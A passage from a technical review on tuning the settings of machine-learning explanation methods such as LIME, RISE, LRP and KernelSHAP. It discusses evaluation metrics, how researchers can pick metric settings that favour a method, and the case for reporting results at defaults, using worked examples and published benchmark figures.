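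The default was the best value in 14 of 20 cases for standard networks, but in only 5 of 20 for robust networks. On every robust network, Meaningful Perturbation worked best with 10 steps instead of the default 500. This agrees with Bansal and colleagues, who saw its heatmap for a robust network settle within about 10 steps. RISE did best on robust networks with a mask size of 3 or 4, and LIME did best with only 20 superpixels on three of the robust networks.

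For all four methods, the search therefore found better settings than the default on some networks. Nourelahi and colleagues don't say how much better these settings were, or which score they used to choose them. A change from 50 to 40 superpixels could reflect a real advantage or a tiny difference in score on 250 photographs.

They kept LIME's default of 1,000 samples because changing the sample count had no significant effect on the accuracy of the explanations. Bansal and colleagues saw LIME's heatmaps change between 500 and 1,000 samples, but such noise largely cancels in an average over 250 photographs, as did the noise from LIME's seed. The result therefore supports leaving the sample count alone in a benchmark, but not when explaining a single picture.

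After tuning, Nourelahi and colleagues scored all the methods on 2,000 other photographs. RISE shared first place with Grad-CAM, which has no numerical settings and takes its heatmap from the network's last convolutional layer. Meaningful Perturbation came last despite tuning. Without the corresponding scores at defaults, we can't tell whether tuning changed any method's rank. The methods also weren't tuned equally. Integrated Gradients kept its suggested 50 steps and its all-zero baseline, although the baseline is the setting that matters most for it.

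Few users would copy this procedure, because it takes so much computation. If each of the 105 combinations in the RISE search used its own masks, the search would need about 400,000 runs of the classifier per photograph. At the speed Nourelahi and colleagues report for RISE, 250 photographs would take about 30 hours per network.

Another method with many settings is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the output and passes a quantity called relevance backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, tuned its γ-rule. If $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, $w_{jk}$ its weight towards neuron $k$ in the next layer, and $w_{jk}^+$ the positive part of that weight, the rule is

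$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\,(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_i a_i\,(w_{ik} + \gamma w_{ik}^+)}\,R_k$$

Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 2 and two inputs, both with activation 1, whose weights are 3 and −1. With γ = 0, the inputs receive relevances of 3 and −1. With γ = 1, they receive 2.4 and −0.4, and with γ = 10, about 2.06 and −0.06. The total is always 2, but a larger γ shrinks the negative relevance, so the explanation shows less of the evidence against the prediction.

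A user can choose a different γ for each layer. Pahde and colleagues divided the layers of VGG-13, an image classifier, into four groups and tried six values from 0 to 10 for each group. They ran all 1,296 combinations on both the original network and a rewritten version, for a total of 2,592 configurations. They scored these for faithfulness, localisation, robustness to small changes in the input, conciseness, and how much the heatmap changes when the method explains a different class.

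The rewriting, called canonization, merges normalisation layers into their neighbours. A layer that doubles its input, followed by one that triples it, computes the same function as a single layer that multiplies by six. But LRP can give different heatmaps for the two versions, because its output depends on how the function is divided into layers. Whether to rewrite the network is therefore also a setting, though users may not think of it as one.

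A high γ in the early layers improved faithfulness, localisation and conciseness. γ there also had the most influence on robustness, while γ in the final layers mattered most when the explained class changed. Rewriting the network changed which γ was most faithful in the early layers, so a user should decide whether to rewrite it before tuning γ. The best overall combination was different for each score. Pahde and colleagues give no figure for how much the best combinations improved on the preset rules that LRP users normally choose.

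They do give such figures for the rewriting alone. The table shows faithfulness before and after the rewriting for two preset combinations of LRP rules and for Excitation Backprop, a related method.

| Network | LRP-α2β1 | LRP-ε+ | Excitation Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.35 → 0.36 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.29 → 0.29 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.24 → 0.27 |
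| DenseNet-121 | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.15 → 0.31 |

Rewriting the network produces large gains for DenseNet-121 and almost none for ResNet-18. On EfficientNet-B0, it moves LRP-α2β1 from first place to last. Someone comparing these methods on EfficientNet-B0 would reach opposite conclusions about LRP-α2β1 depending on whether they had rewritten the network, although its outputs are the same in both versions.

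### When each score needs retrained models

Data attribution methods explain a prediction by its training examples instead of its input features, scoring each example by its influence on the prediction. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested several of these methods on a small network for handwritten digits, a larger one for photographs, and the language model GPT-2.

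Wang and colleagues used the linear datamodeling score. To compute it, they retrained the model 50 times on random subsets of the training data. For each subset, they added up the influence of its examples and used the total to predict the retrained model's output. The score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual outputs. They varied one or two settings at a time in a grid around the values from the original papers.

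Most of the methods turned out to be sensitive to at least one setting. An important one is the regularisation $\lambda$ in influence functions, a family of methods that estimate how a prediction would change if a training example counted for slightly more. One version computes

$$\tau(z', z_i) = -\nabla f(z')^{\top}\,(F + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i)$$

where $z'$ is the input to explain, $z_i$ a training example, $f$ the model's output, $L$ the training loss, and $F$ a matrix that approximates how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A direction with curvature $c$ gets the factor $1/(c + \lambda)$. Suppose that one direction has a curvature of 1 and another 0.0001. With $\lambda$ = 0.0001, the factors are about 1 and 5,000, so the nearly flat direction dominates. With $\lambda$ = 0.01, they are about 1 and 99. For one influence-function method, this same change in $\lambda$ tripled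 the score.

The best settings did not carry over between datasets. Besides $\lambda$, a user can choose which copy of the model, saved during training, the method analyses. The copy saved after five passes through the training data was best for the digits but performed poorly for the photographs.

Settings also interacted. TRAK saves computation by compressing gradients into fewer dimensions. Its inventors had noticed that the score fell when they kept more dimensions, even though more dimensions preserve more information. Wang and colleagues found that TRAK with 8,192 dimensions does badly when $\lambda$ is low but better than with fewer dimensions once $\lambda$ is tuned. Someone who tuned the number of dimensions first, at a low $\lambda$, would therefore have chosen too few.

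Wang and colleagues think this score takes too much computation to use for tuning in practice, since such tests often require hundreds or thousands of retrained models. The same retrained models can score every setting, so a larger grid doesn't require more of them. But if a model took weeks to train, retraining it even 50 times is impractical.

They therefore propose a rule for choosing $\lambda$ that needs no retraining. They noticed that as $\lambda$ grows, the score usually rises to a single peak and then falls. To locate the peak, they replace the rank correlation with an ordinary correlation over all subsets of a given size, because they can differentiate the ordinary correlation with respect to $\lambda$. From this analysis they derive a substitute indicator that doesn't use retrained models. They report that it works well for several influence-function methods on different datasets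 and models. A package could use such a rule as an adaptive default.

### Gains over defaults

The table compares the studies on three points that affect how far their results support tuning.

| Study | Did tuning change the ranking of methods? | Inputs for choosing and for scoring | Gain over defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visani and colleagues | only one method | the same input, by design | not reported |
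| Cugny and colleagues | unknown, no ranking at defaults | no separate test inputs reported | not reported |
| Kriš and colleagues | unknown, no ranking at defaults | no separate test inputs reported | not reported |
| Nourelahi and colleagues | unknown, no ranking at defaults | separate: 250 and 2,000 photographs | better settings found, size not reported |
| Pahde and colleagues | yes for rewriting, on one network; only one method for γ | no separate test inputs reported | up to 0.16 in faithfulness for rewriting; not reported for γ |
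| Wang and colleagues, grid search | compared settings within each method | the same score for both | threefold between two values of $\lambda$, which is not a gain over a default |

Choosing and scoring settings on the same inputs exaggerates the benefit of tuning, because the best score is partly due to luck on those inputs. If ten settings are equally good and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of the ten will look about 0.015 better than it is, on average. With 35 settings, it will look about 0.021 better. In practice the bias is usually smaller, because all settings run on the same inputs and share some of the error. Still, the gap between the top two methods in o-MEGA's ranking is only 0.022.

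OptiLIME chooses a new width for every prediction, so testing that width on other predictions would make no sense. A suitable check would be to draw fresh samples around the same input and measure the fit again. Wang and colleagues' rule for $\lambda$ doesn't use the retrained models, so their outputs can still serve as an independent test of the chosen value.

Some of the missing comparisons would have required little or no extra work. The grids of Nourelahi and colleagues included the default for all four methods, so the search already scored each default on the 250 photographs. AutoXAI also scores the defaults before it starts searching. Publishing those scores in the same units as the tuned ones would have shown how much tuning improved on the defaults, at least on the inputs used for the search.

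## Why is there no standard tuning procedure?

A developer can tune a classifier by counting its errors on held-out labelled examples, but explanations have no such labels. Researchers who have tuned explanation methods had to pick a substitute score, and they picked different ones.

Alber writes that "no clear selection metric exists". *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (Tětková, Dreier and colleagues, 2024), which explains networks that detect damaged barley grains, goes further and concludes that "automatic hyperparameter tuning is not possible for explanations". Taken literally, this is wrong, since AutoXAI and o-MEGA tune hyperparameters automatically. But the paper's reason is that no single metric measures the overall quality of an explanation, so a user can automate the search but not the choice of which metric to optimize. How much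 this matters depends on how far the metrics disagree.

### Disagreement between metrics

Metrics for evaluating explanations disagree a lot. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduces LATEC, a benchmark that ranks 17 explanation methods on 20 metrics. Eleven of the metrics are meant to measure faithfulness, six measure stability, and three measure complexity (how concise an explanation is).

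One of the methods is LRP Attention, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformer networks. On images, it came first on three of the faithfulness metrics, between fourth and tenth on five, 16th on two and last on one. Its rank varied widely even between metrics with similar designs. It came first on Pixel Flipping and 16th on IROF, although both metrics remove parts of the image in order of attribution and measure how the model's output changes. The difference is that IROF removes whole segments at a time.

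Klein and colleagues also tested how often the metrics agreed on a method's rank significantly more than random rankings would. For four of the methods, including the sliding patch, they did so in only about 27 per cent of cases. The metrics agreed much more often on KernelSHAP, though on images this was mainly because most of them ranked it near the bottom.

Averaging the metrics doesn't remove the problem, because the user still has to decide how to weight them. The table gives average ranks on images, calculated from the published ranks. Lower ranks are better.

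| | LRP Attention | LRP |
|---|---|---|
| 11 faithfulness metrics | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 6 stability metrics | 8.2 | 11.2 |
| 3 complexity metrics | 12.3 | 1.0 |
| Average over all 20 metrics | 8.5 | 10.4 |
| Average over the three criteria | 9.3 | 8.2 |

LRP Attention ranks first if all metrics are weighted equally, but LRP ranks first if all criteria are weighted equally. LRP's lead depends entirely on the complexity metrics, which Klein and colleagues distrust. These metrics treat every pixel separately, so they score a few scattered pixels better than a compact region that a person would find easier to read.

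LATEC compares methods rather than settings, so it doesn't directly show that the best settings for a single method depend on the metric. Pahde and colleagues found that they do for LRP, with a different best combination of γ values for each metric.

### Settings of the metrics

After choosing a metric, a researcher still has to choose its settings. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, examined how much a researcher could gain by choosing them strategically. They used a deletion test that removes pixels in groups. The score is the area under the curve of the model's outputs, and lower is better.

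The experiment used only values common in the literature, so that a reader would have no obvious reason to object to any of them. There were three group sizes, three ways of replacing the pixels (two kinds of random noise, and blurring) and a choice of whether to normalise the attributions, making 18 combinations for each dataset. The explanation methods were LRP, KernelSHAP and saliency (a heatmap of the plain gradient).

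Changing only how pixels were altered could change which method ranked first. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, saliency scored 20.2, KernelSHAP 23.9 and LRP 25.2 when uniform noise replaced the pixels (lower scores are better). When the pixels were blurred instead, LRP moved from last to first with 19.3, ahead of saliency with 23.0 and KernelSHAP with 24.9.

Wickstrøm and colleagues define two kinds of manipulation. In intra-manipulation, the researcher picks the metric settings that give one method its best score. In inter-manipulation, the researcher tries to improve one method's position relative to its competitors. If $F$ is the score, with higher values better, $e_m$ the explanation from the favoured method, and $A$ the set of allowed settings, the researcher looks for the setting $a$ that solves

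$$\max_{a \in A}\; F(e_m; a) - \sum_{m' \neq m} F(e_{m'}; a)$$

Intra-manipulation cut the scores to between 18 and 34 per cent of their values at the usual settings. Part of this drop is probably arithmetic, because the scores appear to be sums over the steps of the test. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so removing 56 at a time takes 14 steps instead of the usual 28, and the sum would halve even if the model responded in the same way. A change like this affects all the methods similarly, so it matters less for rankings.

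The results of inter-manipulation are therefore more informative. The table shows which method came first on each dataset.

| Dataset | Usual settings | Settings chosen to favour LRP | To favour saliency | To favour KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | saliency | LRP | saliency | saliency |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | saliency | saliency | saliency | saliency |
| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) | LRP | LRP | saliency | KernelSHAP |
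| ImageNet | saliency | saliency | saliency | saliency |

On the X-rays, a researcher could make any of the three methods rank first, although KernelSHAP's lead was narrow (19.55 to 19.95). On clothing and ImageNet, saliency ranked first whichever method the researcher favoured.

The rankings on ImageNet may be less stable than they appear in the table. To counter manipulation, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods at every allowed setting and averaging the ranks. On ImageNet, saliency had the worst average rank of the three, so it can't have come first at every setting. The search seems to have missed the settings where saliency lost, perhaps because the formula compares sums of scores instead of ranks.

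Averaging over settings makes manipulation harder, but someone still has to decide which settings to allow. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen set could make the problem worse. The average ranks also depend on which other methods are compared.

### Tests of the metrics

If researchers could identify the best metric, they could all tune on it. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduces MetaQuantus, a tool for testing metrics. It checks how a metric's scores change when noise is added to the picture or to the network's weights, because there are no known correct explanations to check the scores against.

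If the noise is too weak to change the prediction, the scores should stay about the same and the metric should rank the explanation methods as before. If the noise is strong enough to change the prediction, the scores should become clearly worse. MetaQuantus measures each of these four behaviours on a scale from 0 to 1 and averages the results.

On ImageNet, Pixel Flipping averaged 0.70 and Faithfulness Correlation only 0.48. Faithfulness Correlation hides random groups of pixels and measures whether groups with larger attributions change the output more. Under weak noise, the three explanation methods tested kept their rank 34 per cent of the time when the noise was in the picture and 33 per cent when it was in the weights. Random rankings would agree a third of the time, so this metric's ranking for a single picture was no more repeatable than chance, though an average over many pictures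 could be steadier.

Hedström and colleagues also tried to use MetaQuantus to choose a metric's settings. They ran Faithfulness Correlation in 12 configurations, combining three replacements for hidden pixels (black, uniform noise and the mean) with four group sizes from 28 to 128 pixels. They recommend the best configuration, which used the mean and groups of 102 pixels. But the 12 results were so similar that they give little reason to prefer one configuration to another.

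This is compatible with the large effects that Wickstrøm and colleagues found. MetaQuantus measures only how configurations react to noise, and two configurations can react to noise in the same way but still rank explanation methods differently.

Hedström and colleagues stress that a reliable metric need not be valid, meaning it may not measure what it is supposed to. An extreme example is a "metric" that ignores the explanation and returns the model's confidence in its original answer. Weak noise would hardly change this score and strong noise would lower it, so the metric would probably do well in MetaQuantus. But it would be useless for tuning, because every explanation of a given prediction would get the same score. Tests like these can rule out bad metrics, but they can't identify the one that everyone should tune on.

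### Tuning and scoring on the same metric

Suppose a researcher tunes a method on a deletion test that turns pixels black, then uses the same test to show that tuning helped. The improvement may come only from the fact that the method and the test both use black pixels.

A picture with two pixels is enough to show how this happens. Brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the model computes

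$$f = 3(1 - x_1) + 2x_2$$

so a dark first pixel and a bright second pixel both raise the score. In the picture, the first pixel is black and the second is white, which gives a score of 5. The researcher explains this score with Integrated Gradients, whose default baseline is white in this example, and considers black as an alternative.

| Baseline | Attributions | Scores as pixels turn black | Average | Scores as pixels turn white | Average |
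|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| white (default) | (3, 0) | 5, 3 | 4 | 2, 2 | 2 |
| black | (0, 2) | 3, 3 | 3 | 5, 2 | 3.5 |

The first pixel is already black, so it gets no credit with the black baseline, and turning it black in the deletion test changes nothing. The black baseline therefore puts the pixels in the best order for this test. The researcher selects that baseline and reports that tuning improved the average from 4 to 3.

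Testing on new pictures wouldn't expose the problem. It protects against settings that did well by luck on the first set, but the test would turn pixels black in the new pictures too, so the black baseline would keep its advantage. A test that turned pixels white would show that tuning had made the explanation worse, from 2 to 3.5.

Both sets of attributions are correct, since they compare the picture with different baselines. The improvement from 4 to 3 shows that attributions from a black baseline are good for predicting what happens when pixels turn black. That is useful to someone who wants to predict this, but it isn't evidence that the explanation is more faithful in general.

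A fairer check would score the tuned method on one or more tests that use a different replacement. If the improvement persists, it is unlikely to come from the method and the test sharing a baseline. If it doesn't, as in this example, the researcher must again choose between metrics.

In LATEC, Klein and colleagues chose the settings of the explanation methods by eye to avoid biasing the metrics. They also report that the results of the top five methods held up under other reasonable settings. But someone choosing by eye may prefer heatmaps that look plausible, so this replaces a known bias with one that is harder to measure.

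### The cost of tuning

Tuning also takes a lot of computation, and scoring the explanations can take more than producing them. LIME's kernel width should take little computation to tune, because it affects only the weights in the regression. The 1,000 outputs that Alber's code computes for one explanation can be reused for every width.

However, each width produces a different explanation, which needs its own score. A deletion test that removes 224 pixels at a time from an ImageNet picture takes 224 runs of the model. Testing ten widths therefore takes 2,240 runs per picture, more than twice as many as LIME itself uses.

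Averaging over metric settings, as Wickstrøm and colleagues recommend, would require much more computation. With their three group sizes and three replacements, scoring one explanation takes 2,352 runs, so testing ten widths on 250 pictures would take about 5.9 million. That is feasible for a classifier that processes 1,000 pictures a second, which would need just over an hour and a half, but the same number of runs could be infeasible for a large language model. Wickstrøm and colleagues used 1,000 pictures from MNIST but only 100 from ImageNet because of the computation involved.

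The developer may have to repeat the tuning for every new model, since the best settings can differ between networks that do the same task. Retuning also makes explanations harder to compare. If a bank retrains its credit model and then retunes LIME, a different explanation for the same applicant may reflect the new model or just the new kernel width. To find out which, the bank would also have to run LIME with the old settings on the new model.

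Settings can sometimes be reused from one dataset to another. Klein and colleagues found that most settings worked well across datasets of the same type, such as different collections of images. They judged this by eye, so their finding supports reusing settings that give reasonable heatmaps, but it doesn't show that the same settings would score best on every dataset.

### Settings that users can tune without labels

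Tuning is possible for settings that only control approximation error, such as the number of samples. A user can raise this number until the explanation stops changing, which requires no labels or faithfulness metric.

A simple procedure is to run the method twice with different seeds and compare the attributions. If they differ by more than the user can tolerate, the user doubles the number of samples and tries again. Suppose each attribution has a standard deviation of 0.02 at 1,000 samples. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.028. Reducing each attribution's standard deviation to 0.005 would take about 16,000 samples, because a fourfold reduction requires 16 times as many.

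The tolerance should depend on how the user will use the explanation. If a bank must tell an applicant the main reason for a refusal, the noise has to be small compared with the gap between the top two features. A rough heatmap can tolerate much more noise. An absolute tolerance also avoids a weakness in the criterion Müller and colleagues used, which can count a method as converged while a lot of noise remains.

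But if the software always evaluates the same subsets, as the repeatable version of KernelSHAP does, two runs will be identical no matter how poor the approximation is. The user should therefore also check that the attributions stay the same when the number of samples increases. With some methods the attributions may never settle, as happened with Meaningful Perturbation on a standard ResNet, but the user at least learns that the number of steps is affecting the result.

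This procedure could become a standard for choosing sample counts, integration steps and the size of the background sample. It can't be used to choose a kernel width or a baseline. LIME, for example, converges at every kernel width, but the answer it converges to depends on the width.

A synthetic model can help with those settings because the researcher knows how it works. Bladen and colleagues varied LIME's kernel width in their simulation where the output is 1 only if two features both exceed a threshold. They tried widths from 0.2 to 3.2 times the median distance between data points. Narrower kernels made it clearer that the first feature has no effect when the second is below its threshold.

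This is a reason to prefer a narrow kernel if the user wants to know about local effects rather than average ones. But the chosen width is hard to carry over to a real model. The narrowest kernel may work for a rule with two thresholds but leave too few useful samples when a model has 100 features. Bladen and colleagues say there is no widely accepted criterion for choosing these settings on real data, where the structure is unknown.

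Hedström and colleagues point out that a model trained on synthetic data may not use the features the researcher intended, so correct explanations require perfect knowledge of the model itself, not just of how the data were generated. A researcher can write the model by hand to be sure which features it uses, but it will then resemble a trained network even less. Synthetic models are most useful for ruling out settings that fail on simple cases and for measuring the error of methods that approximate a defined quantity such as the Shapley value.

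### Criteria from outside the model

For some tasks, expert annotations could provide a criterion that doesn't depend on an evaluation metric for explanations, but Tětková and colleagues found them difficult to define. Barley with pink fusarium, a fungal infection, may look slightly pink all over, so the expert might have to mark the whole grain. On a grain that has lost part of its husk, the evidence could be the bare patch or its edge.

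The grain study ended up with one annotator and used only the pictures where the annotation seemed obvious, 173 for the infection and 145 for the missing husk. Settings tuned on these pictures might not suit the difficult cases, where a grain inspector would most want an explanation. Expert annotations also have the same weakness as localisation, since the network may rely on something the expert doesn't look at.

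A better criterion is whether the explanation helps people do their task. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) regard tests with people as the gold standard for this in *Unifying VXAI*, their review of how researchers evaluate explanations. These tests should measure performance rather than satisfaction, because people tend to trust a prediction more when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation closely.

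A hospital, for example, could choose settings for an explanation method by giving doctors a mixture of correct and incorrect predictions and counting how many errors they catch with each configuration. The choice would then have a clear practical reason, but the test requires a lot of people. Comparing 18 configurations with 30 doctors each would take 540 doctors, so in practice the hospital could test only two or three. The result would also apply only to that task. An explanation that helps doctors catch errors may not help a developer find out why the model makes them.

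Developers can create their own criterion by planting a fault. They might add a small watermark to the training pictures of one class, train a network, and look for the settings at which the heatmap highlights the watermark. They can check that the network uses the watermark by removing it from a picture and seeing whether the prediction changes. This is a sound way to choose settings for finding watermarks and similar local faults, but it gives little guidance for faults spread over the whole picture, such as a slight colour cast, which may require a larger patch or a different baseline.

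### Towards a common protocol

A common tuning protocol would have to specify a search algorithm, the question the explanation should answer, the metric to tune on and its settings, and a different metric for checking the result. Dembinsky and colleagues say that the field lacks standard evaluation protocols and agreement on metrics.

One framework is meant to make the choice of metrics more systematic. It sorts the metrics from a review of 362 publications into 41 groups, and classifies the groups by the type of explanation, the context that the evaluation needs, and seven desirable qualities, including fidelity, consistency and efficiency. A researcher who cares about fidelity can use the framework to find the relevant metrics and to see when two papers have used similar ones under different names.

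Shared data would also help. Wickstrøm and colleagues propose an open database of standardised benchmark results, and Klein and colleagues have published about 327,000 heatmaps and 378,000 scores from LATEC. Researchers can use these to try a new metric on explanations that others have already scored. Tuning would require heatmaps of the same predictions at many settings, but LATEC's main results use the settings that Klein and colleagues chose for each dataset.

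A more modest approach is to standardise one setting at a time, as Wang and colleagues did in 2025 with their rule for $\lambda$ in influence functions. They could use retrained models as an outside check on that rule. For a kernel width or a baseline, researchers would first have to agree on what to check against.

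## Why do some benchmarks report results at defaults?

There is no standard way to tune explanation methods, so anyone who compares many of them has to choose a configuration for each. The easiest choice is the software's default. Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2022) used defaults throughout their benchmark, *Compare-xAI*, because they wanted to measure what a data scientist gets without tuning. Other researchers have kept the defaults because tuning takes too much work or assumes knowledge that users lack.

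### Functional tests

Compare-xAI consists of functional tests, which in software engineering check a program's output without looking at how the program works. Each test has a dataset, a model and an assertion about what a correct explanation must look like. In the "cough and fever" test, a model made of decision trees learns from 20,000 synthetic rows to output 80 if a patient has both symptoms and 0 otherwise. The two symptoms play the same role, so an explanation method should give them equal importance. The method scores 1 if the two importance values are equal and 0 if they differ by more than one unit.

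A quarter of the patients have both symptoms, so the average output is 20. For a patient with both, the Shapley values split the rise from 20 to 80 equally, giving each symptom 30. A simpler method might follow the tree from the top and credit each symptom with the change at its split. If the tree splits on cough first, the average output rises from 20 to 40 at that split and from 40 to 80 at the fever split. The method then gives cough 20 and fever 40, so it fails to split the rise equally.

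Belaid and colleagues took all their tests from earlier papers and kept only one for each requirement a user might have. They left out any test for which two opposite explanations could both be correct. The tests check for a pattern, such as two equal values, rather than exact numbers.

These rules reduce, but don't eliminate, the influence of defaults that determine which question an explanation answers. LIME's kernel width, for instance, can affect the "cough and fever" test only through sampling noise, because swapping the two symptoms changes neither the model nor the distances. But the convention for missing features can still affect a test of whether a method identifies a feature that the model doesn't use. Under the conditional convention, such a feature gets credit if it is correlated with one that the model does use, and some researchers regard that as informative.

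In the preprint, Belaid and colleagues sort the tests into five categories: fidelity, fragility (whether someone can manipulate the explanation), stability, simplicity and stress (whether the method can handle large inputs). The average over the five is the comprehensibility score, which is meant to reflect how much effort a person needs to interpret a model correctly. They reason that each failed test means an extra operation for the user, such as running the method several times and averaging the results. The score doesn't distinguish between a failure that the user can fix by changing one number and one that no setting can fix.

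The preprint covers more than 16 methods and more than 22 tests. The conference version, *Compare-xAI* (2023), has results for 13 methods and 11 tests and does not include a simplicity category. In the preprint, no method passed every test, and half had a comprehensibility score between 0.70 and 0.85. The median method failed 17.6 per cent of its tests and partly failed another 38.7 per cent.

### One run, no fixed seed, no tuning

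Belaid and colleagues run each experiment once, don't fix the random seed, and don't tune any settings. They do this to imitate data scientists who neither repeat an experiment nor check how noise affects it. They leave expert users to future work.

A single run is a noisy measure of what people get when they run a method once. If a method passes a test in 70 per cent of runs, 70 per cent of these users will see a correct explanation, but a benchmark that runs it once will record either a pass or a failure. A tester has to run the method many times, scoring each run separately, to estimate that rate.

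Belaid and colleagues reply that the benchmark is stable because it averages over many tests. But the average method was eligible for only about 12 tests, and averaging by category gives some tests heavy weight. They list only one test for fragility. If that is the only test in its category, passing it instead of failing raises the comprehensibility score by 0.2, which is more than the width of the range that contains half of the methods.

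Belaid and colleagues report results at defaults because they want to score explanation methods as people use them. There are no precise methods or public tools for tuning, so they suppose that users keep the defaults. They call this "a common misuse" and reproduce it on purpose. Around half of the methods in their benchmark have at least one "binary parameter", and some would perform differently after tuning. Some also adapt their settings to the model, the size of the dataset or the task, and the benchmark leaves these adaptive rules in place.

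A binary parameter is an on/off switch, such as LIME's option to divide features into quartiles. Kernel widths and sample counts are not binary, so probably more than half of the methods have something to tune. The claim about tools was also too strong, since OptiLIME had appeared in 2020 and AutoXAI, a public tuning tool, came out in the same year as the preprint. But neither had become standard, so it's still plausible that most users had never tried one.

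The word "misuse" doesn't fit the rest of the argument very well. If nobody knows a precise way to tune, keeping the defaults is often the most reasonable choice. It is clearly a mistake only when the user could easily have done better, for example by increasing the number of samples until the explanation stopped changing.

A rule against tuning also can't settle the value of a setting that has no default. SHAP doesn't supply background data for KernelSHAP, so the tester has to choose some. In the "cough and fever" test, this choice can decide the result. If the model has learned the rule exactly, then for a patient with both symptoms the two attributions differ by

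$$\phi_{\text{cough}} - \phi_{\text{fever}} = 80\,(p_{\text{fever}} - p_{\text{cough}})$$

where $p$ is the share of background rows with each symptom. Suppose a tester draws 100 rows at random, and 53 of them have a fever and 47 have a cough. The difference is 4.8, so KernelSHAP fails. With 100 random rows it would pass only about one time in six, because the two counts can differ by no more than one. With all 20,000 rows, it would nearly always pass. Both testers could say that they had used SHAP's defaults and tuned nothing.

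### Do users keep the defaults?

Belaid and colleagues support their rules with *Interpreting Interpretability*, a 2020 study by Kaur, Nori and colleagues of how data scientists use interpretability tools. According to the passages Belaid and colleagues quote, participants misused the tools by relying on them too much or too little, and several trusted the tools because they were publicly available and widely used, without fully understanding them.

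These observations are about trust and understanding, not settings. People who trust a tool without understanding it may well leave its settings alone, but they may also copy code from a tutorial, including its settings. The study makes it plausible that many users keep the defaults, but it doesn't show how many do.

There is some evidence that researchers often change the default settings. Yuan and colleagues found that published work used background data of various sizes, and Müller and colleagues raised Captum's sample counts. But researchers who write about explanation methods probably change settings more often than other users do. One could measure this more directly by collecting public code that calls LIME and counting how often it sets the kernel width. Belaid and colleagues don't cite any such count.

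Even if nearly everyone keeps the defaults, those defaults differ between packages. A benchmark of the original LIME package is weak evidence of how LIME performs in DIANNA, where the default kernel is usually much wider.

Testing at defaults is useful even if only a sizeable minority of users keep them, because those users need a score at defaults when they decide which package to install. It also evaluates both the software and the method described in a paper, and Belaid and colleagues say they want to show the contrast between the two.

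Tests of this kind can find faults in the software. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small neural networks by hand, so that they knew exactly how each one used its inputs, and wrote a separate test for each kind of behaviour. While doing this, they found an implementation discrepancy in a popular library.

Reporting results at defaults can also expose a bad default. In one of the tests by Lee and colleagues, the output depends on a feature being zero, as when a heart rate of 0 means that the patient's heart has stopped. Integrated Gradients fails this test with a baseline of zeros, for the same reason that it ignored a blood sugar of 0, but it can pass with another baseline. Someone who tuned the baseline first might never see the failure, while a user who had never heard of baselines would get an explanation that left out the stopped heart.

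### Knowledge and effort

Other researchers have defended defaults on more practical grounds. In *MRxaI*, Blake, Chockler and colleagues (2023) compared five explanation tools on a network that detects brain tumours in MRI scans. They give three reasons for not tuning the tools: tuning requires the user to know which values are suitable, tuning every tool would be impractical, and settings tuned for one model and dataset might fail on others.

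Each explanation's score measures how well it matches a radiologist's outline of the tumour. The score is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1, for overlap, closeness of the centres and similarity of size. The last column gives the average number of separate areas in an explanation, which is ideally 1.

| Tool | Score | Separate areas |
|---|---|---|
| ReX | 0.55 | 1.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.41 | 9.1 |
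| SHAP | 0.33 | 12.0 |
| RISE | 0.33 | 2.6 |
| LIME | 0.28 | 2.4 |

ReX, which won, searches for a part of the image that produces the same classification on its own. Hana Chockler is an author of both ReX and this comparison.

The first reason seems the best of the three. A doctor can't be expected to know how many masks RISE needs. But in a hospital, the person who installs the software would probably choose the settings, and might know more. Blake and colleagues point out that default settings are rarely optimised for medical images, and they would like tools to have few settings that need tuning, or defaults made for the field. Their results therefore show what happens when a hospital installs a general-purpose tool and changes almost nothing.

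The second reason rules out an exhaustive search but not a small one. Blake and colleagues did a small search for SHAP, which hides parts of an image by blurring them and requires the user to specify the size of the blur window. They tried several sizes, found that no single one was ideal and that some gave empty explanations, and settled on 64 by 64 pixels. They could have tried a few values for the other tools too.

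As for the third reason, Blake and colleagues had 1,252 suitable scans, enough to tune the settings on some and score on the rest, provided that all scans of the same patient were in the same part. A good score on the second part wouldn't prove that the tuned settings also worked for another network or hospital, but a good score at the defaults wouldn't prove that the defaults did either.

The comparison didn't use defaults for every setting either. Besides choosing SHAP's blur window, Blake and colleagues set the number of altered copies of each image to 2,000 where a tool had such a setting. For RISE, they chose 2,000 to match the average amount of work that ReX did. That is a quarter of the 8,000 masks that Nourelahi and colleagues took as RISE's default. When Blake and colleagues discuss LIME's poor result, they refer to its default of 1,000 copies, so it is unclear whether LIME used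 1,000 or 2,000. ReX had no default for how to divide up the image, and they chose a uniform distribution.

RISE's result shows how much such choices can matter. Each mask hid only about 10 per cent of the image, and the network still detected a tumour in 77 per cent of the masked copies. The masks almost never covered the front of the head, which is why RISE often highlighted that region. Blake and colleagues expect that a different seed would have changed this.

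They had fixed the seed, so RISE used the same masks for every scan, and the same accident affected all 1,252. If RISE had drawn new masks each time, such accidents would have partly cancelled out, as the effects of LIME's seed did in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. The rule in Compare-xAI is better on this point because it leaves the seed free, which lets a tool draw new masks for each image.

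### Departures from the defaults

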